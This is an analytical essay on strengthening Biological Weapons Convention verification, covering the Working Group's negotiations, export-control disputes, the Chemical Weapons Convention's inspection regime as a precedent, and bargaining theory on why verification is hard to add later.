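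None of the interviewees could name a partnership that had begun with a match in the database. Some governments may not want to advertise their weaknesses, even though only other parties can see the requests, and some don't know exactly what to ask for. A government often approaches the Implementation Support Unit instead, whose few staff look for a suitable donor and introduce the two directly. These introductions have reportedly worked, but the database doesn't record them, so its count of requests and offers probably understates cooperation. The parties also encourage one another to report on their Article X work every two years. Only twelve states and the European Union have filed reports, 39 in all, and many interviewees didn't read them.

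More surprisingly, given the quarrels of the 1990s, interviewees broadly supported export controls as such, whatever their region, income or negotiating group. Several, including some from the NAM, thought that controls made cooperation easier because sellers could be confident that buyers had proper safeguards. One observed that the Australia Group had in effect set a world standard, so importers knew in advance what suppliers would expect.

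The complaints were mostly about how governments use the controls. One NAM delegation said that properly run controls need not hold back legitimate work but that officials could easily misuse them. Because almost any biological equipment has some dual use, a government can nearly always find a security reason for refusing an export. If it doesn't disclose the reason, the buyer cannot challenge the decision or fix the problem. Some delegations still wanted a BWC export control system with a body to settle disputes. Opponents replied, as in 2001, that a government responsible for keeping weapons from spreading cannot hand export decisions to somebody else.

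Interviewees disagreed about how often refusals happen. Britain and the United States report few, and several people thought the complaints were exaggerated. But licensing figures leave out sales that companies never attempt. A company may decide that a small order from a country under sanctions isn't worth the paperwork or the risk of offending the US government, even if the law exempts medical goods. One refusal may also stop an institute's research for a year, even though it barely changes the exporter's statistics.

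The researchers invited 170 people and offices in 85 countries, without aiming for a representative sample. Thirteen delegations declined and most invitees never replied, perhaps in some cases because they did not want to talk to an American institution. Several of the states that care most about export controls and sanctions did not take part, so the researchers used their earlier public statements instead. With some of the strongest critics of export controls absent, the apparent consensus on them is partly to be expected. The interviews are better evidence that the NAM is divided, which the split UN votes on export restrictions also suggest. The interviews can't show how many NAM members would accept inspections without new rules on exports, and most of the questions were about cooperation.

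### The Working Group's package

The parties set up the Working Group at their Ninth Review Conference in 2022, twenty-one years after the protocol talks collapsed. Its mandate covers seven topics: cooperation under Article X, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for victims of an attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances. The group decides by consensus. It received fifteen working days a year from 2023 to 2026, and the review conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

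The same conference decided to develop two permanent mechanisms, one for cooperation and one for scientific advice, and negotiators have treated them as a pair. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the drafts mirror each other because some delegates think the two mechanisms need equal prominence. This way, supporters of one mechanism don't have to grant the other before getting their own.

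The cooperation mechanism would have an Advisory Group open to every party and a smaller Steering Group to run its programme. An earlier plan by Canada and the Philippines gave the Steering Group 20 members. Under the October 2025 draft, the Steering Group would recommend a programme and the Advisory Group would approve it as a whole package. Parties could use the Advisory Group's meetings to complain about obstacles to cooperation. Iran and the NAM had wanted a body that could also assess whether governments were meeting their Article X duties. Most other proposals converged on a body that would arrange assistance but would not judge compliance or rule on refused exports.

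For scientific advice, parties could send experts to a large Review Group, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 would do much of the writing. Delegates spent a lot of time discussing how to keep these experts independent of the governments that nominated them.

In December 2024 the chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, sought early agreement on the two mechanisms. A special conference would set them up, and the group could then concentrate on its other topics, including verification. The plan had broad support but not consensus. Supporters believed an early success would create momentum. Other governments understandably wanted to settle all the topics together, since a government that already has the part it wants most has less reason to compromise on the rest.

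Under the package, developing states would get a cooperation mechanism soon after the next review conference in 2027, while supporters of verification would get more talks. The October 2025 draft proposes another working group, which would meet for a provisional 20 days a year to study compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations and a possible new organisation. The group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. States would not have to admit inspectors before then, and might not have to afterwards.

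That makes the package easier to accept, since a government can vote for talks on verification without knowing what verification would involve. So far, states would receive assistance in exchange for a promise to keep discussing inspections, so the Working Group's progress is weak evidence of whether developing states would accept inspections in exchange for assistance.

### How much is agreed

The group missed its 2025 target when its December session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). The chair then began to colour-code the draft, using green for text that delegations had agreed in formal session, yellow for text agreed only in informal talks, and white for the rest. By the end of the February 2026 session, about 75 per cent was green or yellow. CBW Events reports that 90.6 per cent was green on the second day of the August session, and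 that 93.5 per cent was green or yellow by the end.

These figures are word counts, and an easy paragraph on training courses may be longer than a disputed clause on export refusals. All the green text is also provisional, because no party is bound by it if the whole report fails. On the opening day in August, several delegations would not turn yellow text green even though they had been present when it was approved in informal talks. The chair told them this was not serious.

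Delegates spent part of the next morning discussing the English word "biannually". Earlier review conferences had encouraged parties to report on Article X "at least biannually", meaning every two years, but the word can also mean twice a year. India wanted to quote the old decision exactly before correcting it. Russia said that the group had no mandate to revise what a review conference had agreed, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. Delegates then learned that the wording was unambiguous in the other five languages.

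Small delegations had more serious trouble. In the middle of the week, the chair moved the hardest subjects into closed groups that met at the same time. Donors had paid for experts from 33 developing countries to attend, but some delegations still had only one person in Geneva for most of the session, who had to choose between groups such as those on verification and money.

### Sanctions, refusals and money

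CBW Events considers sanctions and export refusals probably the hardest subject of all. The NAM calls sanctions "unilateral coercive measures", and Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that American ones violate Article X by keeping out medical supplies. India and Norway led the August talks on this. India's proposal reused language from earlier review conferences and from the chemical treaty, which has a similar clause on development. Delegations accepted a paragraph on transfer restrictions once it was limited to recalling what previous conferences had agreed. They also accepted one of its two sub-paragraphs. The chair had asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to find common wording on transfer controls, but they had not announced a solution by the end of the session.

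Repeating old language adds a paragraph to the report but doesn't change the positions of Senegal and France, because that language already supports both. An importer would gain more from, for instance, a rule requiring exporters to explain a refusal or to consult the buyer's government within a fixed time. Article V of the BWC already lets parties consult about any problem in applying the treaty. Such consultations would leave the decision with the exporter and would answer one of the main complaints about the Australia Group in the Johns Hopkins interviews. But an exporter relying on secret intelligence would still disclose very little.

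The cooperation fund divided governments along less familiar lines. It was supposed to rely on assessed contributions, which every party must pay, but during the talks these became voluntary donations. India described this change in August as a concession. Governments that dislike open-ended obligations are more willing to give voluntarily, but donations can stop after an election, and donors can reserve them for projects they like. In February, delegates had also discussed giving anyone who contributed more than a set share of the fund's annual target the right to observe the Steering Group. Some thought this would give funders too much influence, while others feared that donors would give less without it.

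India had accepted voluntary funding and wanted as many donors as possible. The Netherlands agreed, because it wanted the European Union, which is not a party to the BWC, to be able to contribute. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript of the opening meeting, the Dutch delegate said that without that option his country would give nothing and would regard the fund as defunct from the start. France, Spain, Niger and Colombia also wanted to keep the fund open to other donors. The United States objected. The chair said that the United States had previously been in favour and asked what had changed, but the US delegate replied only that the United States wanted to keep the matter for another time.

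The American objection might have delayed a benefit that developing states had already agreed to accept in a weaker form. It also makes it harder to describe these talks as poor countries refusing verification unless they receive aid. CBW Events suggests that Russia and Iran have raised the most persistent objections, but in August the United States, France and the Netherlands also held back text.

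### Who would be bound, and by what

Almost everyone accepts that the new working group on verification should exist, but they disagree about whether it should aim for legally binding measures. In August, Russia said that it could regard only a legally binding mechanism as valid. The United States wanted to remove the reference to legally binding measures and have the group produce recommendations. Canada proposed a compromise that kept the recommendations and mentioned "possible" legally binding measures, the wording the parties had used in 2022.

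Supporters of binding rules argue that a state with something to hide can decline a voluntary visit, so voluntary checks mostly cover states with nothing to hide. Those who want a mixture reply that voluntary exercises can support a binding core and can start sooner. Russia insists on binding rules, but there is reason to doubt its sincerity. In the protocol talks it tried to leave investigations to the Security Council, where it has a veto, and it risks little by demanding a binding treaty while the United States refuses to discuss one. Russia may have changed its position, but the talks have not yet required it to show this.

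The wording India wanted on equal and non-discriminatory treatment would go in the same paragraph, and no delegation spoke against it. Russia agreed in general but asked whether the verb should be "apply" or "applies", and the chair referred the question to the British delegation. The answer depended on whether the group ended up with measures or a mechanism, which was still undecided.

Agreeing on which obligations inspectors would check is harder than accepting equal treatment in principle. In February the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require parties to destroy or convert any they have. Other delegations pointed out that Article III and some other articles also contain prohibitions. Some wanted verification to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which CBW Events explains as a way of including Article X.

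If verification covered Article X, France might have to justify refusing to sell the freeze-dryer, just as Senegal would have to justify its use of one. Importers would gain real equality, since supplying states would also have something to prove, but this would bring back the denial review that exporters rejected in 2001. The parties would also have to agree on a standard of assistance, which they have never had, because an inspector can't measure compliance with "fullest possible". Late in the August session, a compromise used the language of Article I on prohibitions, and delegations approved almost all the disputed sub-paragraphs on what the verification talks might cover, but they had not resolved the argument about binding measures.

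Two other subjects were so contentious that the chair put them aside at the start of the week. One was whether the new bodies should decide everything by consensus, and the other was how much the annual meeting of parties could decide between review conferences. Supporters of consensus say it protects every state equally. But it would also let one government block an assistance programme or an inspection system for five years at a time.

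The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*, and its outcome is still pending. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without an agreement the whole process could implode and return the parties to where they were in 2021. Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance two mechanisms. But the Protocol covers only use, and a developing state that had spent four years negotiating for a cooperation fund would have little reason to join talks there.

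### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

Little has visibly come of this. CBW Events records no American text on such a system at the February or August 2026 session. At those meetings the United States tried to narrow the scope of verification and avoid binding measures. The chair raised AI in August mainly to warn that researchers had used it to design viruses not found in nature. The October 2025 draft would let the proposed verification group consider new technologies, so the idea could still return there.

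AI software can now quickly do much of the remote monitoring, in many languages, that government experts considered in the early 1990s. It could compare a country's yearly reports with its scientists' publications, or detect that a small company had bought far more growth medium than it needs to make its products.

But the software would have only the information that governments and companies release. Many parties file no yearly reports, and a state with a secret programme would be careful about what it put in them. Purchases and photographs also can't show what a tank of bacteria is for, which is the main legal question. Finding that out usually means talking to the staff, reading the production records and perhaps taking a sample, all of which require permission.

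Better software would make access more important, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 20,000 laboratories and factories worldwide could be used for weapons work and that ten of them are. A very good system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The resulting list has about 209 sites, of which about 200 are innocent. Inspectors with a right of entry could check each one. Without such inspectors, other governments would suspect all 209 sites and have no agreed way to clear the innocent ones.

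Many of those innocent sites might be in developing countries. A system trained mostly on American and European laboratories could easily mistake unfamiliar record-keeping or missing records for concealment. If the United States owned the system and kept its workings secret, an accused government would be no better able to contest the finding than one accused on the basis of secret intelligence, and exporting countries could cite the result as a reason to refuse a licence. Trust would depend on who chose the data, whether the accused could examine the evidence and whether American sites went through the same analysis. Governments would have to negotiate these terms as well as the visits.

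## Why most developing states accepted chemical weapons inspections

Governments agreed on equivalent terms for chemical weapons more than thirty years ago. India, Pakistan, Iran and China opposed much of the biological weapons protocol, but all four belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They accept compulsory declarations, inspections of private factories and, in principle, challenge inspections that they have no right to refuse. In return, supplier states promised to review their export controls, and the parties still disagree about whether the suppliers kept that promise.

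### What inspectors check

The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including those not yet invented. Inspectors need something more definite to look for, so the negotiators listed specific chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The rules also cover large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some could switch to making more dangerous ones.

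| Category | Example | Ordinary use | A plant must declare | Routine inspection possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | Nearly any amount | At every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Urea | Fertiliser | Above 200 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

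A few Schedule 2 chemicals have lower limits, and so do unlisted ones that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

Parties that owned chemical weapons also had to declare and destroy them. Inspectors counted and sealed the stocks, then stayed at the destruction plants whenever the plants were running to confirm that the weapons went in and did not come out. They did this in the United States and Russia as well as India.

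Inspections start from what governments choose to declare. In *The Fight against Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Léval (2011) describes this reliance on good faith as one of the system's weak points. The convention allows surprise inspections to catch a state that lies, but he notes that using them takes strong political will.

### One plant's declaration and inspection

Suppose a company in the Indian state of Gujarat makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink and dye manufacturers. Thiodiglycol is also a direct precursor of mustard gas, so the plant must be able to account for what it makes.

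Before each year begins, the company tells India's National Authority how much it expects to produce. After the year ends, it reports what it produced, used and sold, and for what purposes. The authority passes the figures to the OPCW. The plant's 40 tonnes is well above the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. The OPCW must give India at least 48 hours' notice before a team reaches the site, and the team can stay for up to 96 hours. A urea plant would get 120 hours' notice and a visit of at most a day.

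After a briefing from the plant's staff, the inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records. If the company made 40 tonnes, sold 37 and has 2.5 in its tanks, it has to explain the other half tonne, perhaps as waste or measurement error. The inspectors also look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and check that the reactors and pipes suit the declared work. They can ask for samples but seldom do. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) mentions 200 industry inspections planned for 2025 and only six sampling missions.

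An agreement between India and the OPCW sets out which parts of the site and which records the inspectors may see. They need to confirm that nobody is making mustard gas, which doesn't require knowing the recipe that lets the company undercut its competitors. The OPCW pays its inspectors, so the company mainly gives up several days of its staff's time.

A German plant making 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol would face the same rules, but their burden can vary between countries. For Schedule 3 and unlisted plants, the convention limits inspections in any one country to three a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, with a maximum of twenty. A country with 20 such sites can therefore receive four inspections a year, or one for every five sites. A country with 1,000 sites receives at most one for every fifty. A plant in a small chemical industry is thus more likely to be inspected than one in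 a large industry, though the country receives fewer inspections overall.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared sites. If one party suspects that another is hiding a weapons plant, it can demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The 2001 draft of the biological protocol would instead have required a majority of its council to approve an inspection of a suspect facility.

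The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land. After they arrive, it has up to 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let them in. Five days can pass between the notice and their entry to the site. In the meantime, the state has to record what leaves the site, and inspectors can watch the exits once they get there.

Once inspectors are inside a site, the state can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also open only a sample of rooms, chosen by the inspectors. But if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. A missile factory, for example, could cover a guidance system and still let an inspector confirm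 that the room contains no chemical reactor.

In 1984 the United States proposed inspections practically anywhere at any time, but by 1991 its own officials wanted to protect secret military sites. The compromise, managed access, was therefore not mainly a concession to developing states, though it helped China, India and Pakistan, which had similar worries.

Wasil and colleagues list challenge inspections among the OPCW's core powers, but no party is publicly known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Even the United States, which has publicly accused Russia, Iran and others of violations, has not requested one.

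A government that suspects another of cheating has several reasons not to request an inspection. The suspect may be able to move or clean up a small operation within five days. As in disputes over export refusals, an accusation can expose intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing can seem to clear the suspect. The suspect might also demand an inspection in return. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis, and other governments can cite this if Washington demands access to their sites.

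The convention also has milder procedures. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, used one to ask Sudan to explain allegations of chemical attacks in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the governments began a dialogue under the Executive Council. By March 2026 the OPCW had not received a request it considered well enough supported to justify further action. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), its staff cannot act in such a case on their own initiative. The three governments were thus willing to question another African state but not to send inspectors there.

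The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can tell how many. A state whose rivals have avoided requesting one for almost thirty years may not fear it much.

### What the convention offered

For developing states, the biggest difference between the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that the Convention lets no state keep the weapons it covers. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush still proposed to keep about 2 per cent of the US stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Many developing states saw this as another permanent advantage for the powerful. In May 1991 Bush dropped the demand. He also promised to give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, as the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, recorded that September. The strongest states had by far the most to give up, since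 the United States and Russia eventually had to destroy more than nine-tenths of the world's declared stocks.

No state has a veto in the OPCW, and 26 of the 41 seats on its Executive Council go to Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. This gives developing states far more say over enforcement than they have in the Security Council.

Besides protecting the right to peaceful chemistry, Article XI forbids parties to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Parties must also review their trade rules to make them consistent with the treaty's purpose. Iran and India could reasonably expect these obligations to apply to the Australia Group's export controls. But the article does not name the group, and because it bars only incompatible restrictions, a supplier can argue that the convention allows, and even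 requires, controls that keep chemicals from weapons makers.

The Australia Group's members tried to reassure importers on 6 August 1992, about a month before negotiators finished the text of the convention. Paul O'Sullivan, the Australian ambassador to the talks, announced on their behalf that they would review their export controls "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States Parties" that fully complied with the convention. *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1993 editorial in a newsletter on the treaty, quotes the pledge.

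This was less than many importers wanted. The suppliers promised a review but did not guarantee that it would achieve its aim, and each supplier would decide which parties were complying. In November 1992 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the group would check its work for consistency with the convention, but that Britain would also seek to maintain effective controls (Hansard 1992).

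The convention also penalized states that stayed out by restricting their chemical trade. For the first three years, parties could sell Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party only if it certified what they were for. From April 2000, parties could not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. An ink maker in a country outside the treaty would then have had to get thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, at home or from another non-party. Rich countries faced the same restrictions, and American chemical companies told the Senate in 1997 that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not ratify.

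### Why India, Pakistan and Iran joined

India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996, Pakistan in October 1997 and Iran in November 1997. By then they had good reason to doubt that supplier states would drop their export controls. The Australia Group had argued in November 1994 that its members' export licensing fulfilled the duty never to help anyone make chemical weapons and was consistent with Article XI. Shortly before the convention took effect, it called export controls an "essential practical means" of carrying it out. O'Sullivan's statement may have helped get the text through negotiations in 1992, but it can hardly explain why Pakistan and Iran ratified five years later.

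Iran's parliament told the government to press for equal treatment in inspections and in transfers of chemicals and technology, and to begin withdrawing from the convention if it didn't get it. When Iran ratified, it attached a declaration calling for exclusive export control groups to be disbanded and reserving the right to leave over restrictions that violated the convention. The Australia Group, one of those export control groups, has since grown, yet Iran has not left, so its government evidently had other reasons to value membership in the convention.

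The most likely reason is security. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran on a large scale in the 1980s, and the convention bans those weapons in every neighbouring state that joins. At the parties' conference in November 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, still called his country one of the greatest victims of chemical warfare, in a speech that Javan Online published in full.

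Pakistan may have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because of India. In June 1997 India admitted to having a chemical arsenal of about 1,000 tonnes, after previously denying it, and agreed to destroy it under inspection. Pakistan ratified the convention four months later. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but Pakistan had to ratify to become a member of the organisation that was checking the destruction.

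Equal rules mattered most in India's case. India had rejected the nuclear treaty as unequal, but it praised the chemical treaty as a model of non-discriminatory disarmament. It also wanted to protect its large chemical industry's export markets, and joining early gave it a say in how the new organisation would run. No single inducement explains its decision, but it is hard to imagine India giving up its stockpile if the United States had kept 2 per cent of its own.

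The trade limits probably mattered more to exporters and finance ministries than to generals. Léval's membership figures rise fairly steadily, from 87 parties when the convention took effect to 184 in June 2008, with no obvious rush before the full Schedule 2 ban began in 2000. But most countries with large chemical industries had joined by then, perhaps because they expected the ban.

The states with the strongest security reasons to refuse did not join despite the trade limits. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not parties, and Egypt has long linked its membership to Israel's position on nuclear weapons. South Sudan is not a party either, but this seems due more to weak administration than to refusal.

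Joining required very little of many small states because they had no weapons and few plants to inspect. By November 2025, only 131 of the 193 parties had all the national legislation that the convention requires. The other 62 had partial laws or none, so fewer governments took on much work than the membership figure suggests.

### The record on destruction and inspection

In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile, in the United States, had been destroyed. Eight countries had declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States finished eleven years after the convention's final deadline, and Russia about five years after it. Neither lost its voting rights for being late, although the rules, applied equally, would in theory have allowed this.

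Japan has also been slow to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War. By October 2025, workers had recovered 170,762 items and destroyed 133,659 of them. China says Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027 (Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026)). China raised the delay at the November 2026 conference, where it called on Japan to spend more and hand over information about burial sites.

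Léval counts 3,373 inspections in the first ten years, at both military and industrial sites. Industry inspections fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the OPCW planned to increase them from 200 in 2025 to 210 in 2026 and to its usual target of 241 in 2027. The OPCW repeatedly runs short of money because most parties pay late. In October 2025 it used up its entire reserve, which at best covers only about five weeks of work.

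### Syria's false declaration

Syria is the clearest failure of a system that begins with declarations. It joined in 2013 to avoid American airstrikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, rather than for any of the treaty's inducements. The government declared 26 chemical weapons sites, and other countries helped remove and destroy the chemicals it declared. The OPCW soon found that the declaration was false. It also documented repeated chemical attacks after Syria joined, and in several cases identified Syrian forces as responsible.

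Inspectors detected the deception by comparing Syria's statements with samples, documents and interviews, but they could not end it while Assad remained in power. In April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. They had never done this to a member before, but Syria still did not make an honest declaration.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors visit places they had never been able to enter. In May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) reports 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction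 of 42 bombs, the first declared chemical weapons it had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

Even a willing government can make mistakes that destroy evidence. In August 2025, former officials told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked Syria to keep the cylinders in place, but couldn't visit until the area was safe. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Syria opened an investigation.

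More than 100 undeclared locations may have been part of Assad's programme. In March 2026, the OPCW still considered 19 of the original 26 problems with Syria's declaration unresolved. Syria has neither the money nor the experts to resolve them alone. The OPCW's regular budget does not cover most of the cost, so the work depends on voluntary donations.

### The dispute over naming attackers

Until 2018 the OPCW could usually establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not who. From 2016 a joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations named attackers in Syria, but the team's mandate ended after Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. Britain and other governments then asked the parties to the convention to give the OPCW the power to identify attackers, known as attribution. The parties agreed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24.

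Russia, Iran and Syria were among the opponents. They argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility, that the convention gave the OPCW's staff no such power, and that granting it would require a formal amendment rather than a majority vote. Supporters replied that the parties' conference has a duty to ensure compliance, and that leaving attribution to the Security Council would let Russia protect Syria indefinitely. The legal objection has some force, since the convention has no explicit provision on attribution, but Russia had already used its veto to block attribution through the Security Council.

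China objects more to how the parties now make decisions. *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) says that governments resort to votes too quickly and have weakened the tradition of consensus. It also opposes setting the convention aside to create "a completely separate system", which probably refers to attribution. A developing state that joined a treaty with agreed limits might share this concern even without sympathy for Assad, because a majority could later expand other powers in the same way.

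The new power is also uneven, because the OPCW has a standing instruction to identify attackers only in Syria. Elsewhere, governments would have to agree on an investigation case by case. In January 2026, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

Ukraine is the most pressing case. Both sides in the war accuse each other of using chemical weapons, and OPCW laboratories have confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, in samples that Ukraine collected near the front. The convention lets police use CS against rioters but bans it as a method of warfare. Parties have to declare which riot control chemicals they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections of them, so routine verification is of little help in Ukraine. In *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States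 Parties* (2026), published by Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, the British government called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. That would make attribution less selective, and Russia has an obvious reason to oppose it. In November 2025 the parties declined for the third time in a row to elect Russia to the Executive Council, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET.

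Other attacks have used small amounts of poison that factory inspections were unlikely to catch. Assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill the North Korean leader's half-brother at a Malaysian airport in 2017, and Britain blames Russia for a 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog, had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Using a toxin to kill someone breaks the convention whether or not the convention's schedules list it. Routine inspections can reduce the risk of a large hidden chemical weapons industry, but they can't stop a government from using a few grams of poison to kill someone.

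### Whether membership brought access

The Australia Group kept its export controls on parties to the convention. Its members reaffirmed the 1992 statement in 1994 and 1995, and adopted new export guidelines in June 2002 (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Australia Group Adopts New CBW Export Control Guidelines* (2002)). Léval notes that the group's Australian chair no longer gives the statement much prominence, and that the group has lasted even though founders had meant it to be provisional.

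Membership of the convention did not stop export refusals either. In June 2003 the Australia Group published figures showing that its members refused very few licences compared with the volume of trade. But the refusals fell on the same few countries: the United Arab Emirates, India, Iran and Israel, with Syria and Serbia added in 2002. Israel had not ratified the convention, but India, Iran and the UAE had joined by then and accepted its inspectors. Inspections had not persuaded suppliers to treat India and Iran like other customers. Suppliers may have suspected Iran of things that routine inspections couldn't rule out, and in the UAE they worried about goods passing through Dubai.

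Suppliers argue that export controls do little harm. The US government claimed in a fact sheet that they do not hamper legitimate trade (USINFO, 2004), and the small number of refusals gives this some support. At the 2024 conference of the parties, Australia's ambassador, Gregory French, called multilateral export controls "a cornerstone of the rules that underpin the international system" and promised to keep working on Article XI (*Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French*). Importers have no neutral body to decide whether the controls are compatible with that article, because the convention, like the BWC, gives no one the power to review a refusal.

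India's position improved most clearly when it joined the Australia Group in 2018, after adopting controls that the group's members trusted. Other countries can join only if existing members want to admit them. In 1993, when the group had 25 members, the newsletter's editorial warned that the group would look discriminatory even to states in full compliance, because it had no African member and only one each from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. India and Mexico have since made it more diverse, but China and Iran are still not members.

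The convention did bring other kinds of access. Parties can buy Schedule 2 chemicals from one another, which non-parties cannot, and this benefits countries with a dye or pesticide industry. The OPCW also runs courses and laboratory programmes. In the year before the November 2025 conference, it held 106 training and support events for 2,591 people from all regions. In 2011 the parties adopted a framework for carrying out Article XI that relies mostly on this sort of help. Training chemists to run a laboratory safely is useful, but Iran and India had asked for freer trade, and much of the OPCW's help is for governments to enforce the ban.

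The argument continues. China's 2025 paper calls for more money for cooperation with developing countries, a fairer distribution of seats in the OPCW's decision-making bodies and reform of industry inspections. Cooperation in peaceful chemistry was on the agenda at the conference of 23 to 27 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, but Britain, China and Iran publicly focused mostly on attacks and old weapons. Gharibabadi claimed that American and Israeli strikes had hit about 60 Iranian petrochemical complexes, and protested that some of the chemical plants attacked were under OPCW verification. He also demanded that the foreign governments and companies that had helped Iraq make chemical weapons be held accountable. The Australia Group's founders set out to stop that trade, so Iran has been harmed both by loose export controls and by suppliers' refusals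 to sell.

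## The cooperation problems in adding verification to a treaty

The CWC had inspectors from the start, so a state that joined accepted the ban and the inspections together. Parties to the BWC already have the ban, so any of them can refuse inspectors and keep all the benefits it now gets from the treaty. Political scientists who study arms races and trade talks have described several problems that help explain why verification is hard to add later.

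### Bargaining over a deal that will last

Many theorists used to treat arms control mainly as a problem of cheating. Two states would both gain if both disarmed, but each would gain more by secretly keeping its weapons while the other disarmed. If they expect to interact for many years and can detect cheating, the threat of retaliation can deter both from cheating. On this view, the longer states expect an agreement to last, the easier it is to cooperate.

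*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) points out that states must choose a deal before they can enforce it. In Fearon's model, two states can cooperate on either of two sets of terms. Each prefers a different set, but would rather accept its less preferred terms than have no deal. They hold out, losing something every year, until one gives in. Either state might cheat only after that.

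A long future makes cheating less attractive, because retaliation would go on for longer. But it also makes the better terms more valuable, since the winner will enjoy them for longer, and it makes one more year of delay matter less. Both states therefore hold out longer. If they do not settle immediately, the average delay in the model is

D / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

where D is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, D is 1, each state loses 5 a year and r is 10 per cent, which gives an average delay of one year. If the states cared more about the future and r were 2 per cent, the average delay would be five years.

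States that lose less from having no agreement can wait longer. In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses from delay, so a state can show by waiting that it can manage without a deal. Losses range from 1 to 2 a year. With r at 10 per cent, a state that loses 2 a year gives in at once, one that loses 1.5 waits about four years, and one that loses 1.2 waits about eleven.

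Good verification can even make states bargain harder over a deal's terms, because it makes lopsided deals enforceable. Suppose that cheating is worth 2 a year until it is discovered, that the deal then collapses at a cost of 1 a year, and that r is again 10 per cent. By Fearon's formula, a state that gets 0.5 a year from the deal will keep to it if others would discover cheating within about seven years, and a state that gets only 0.1 will keep to it if they would do so within about four and a half. Faster detection can therefore hold a state to a deal that gives it little, so the other side has more reason to fight for such a deal.

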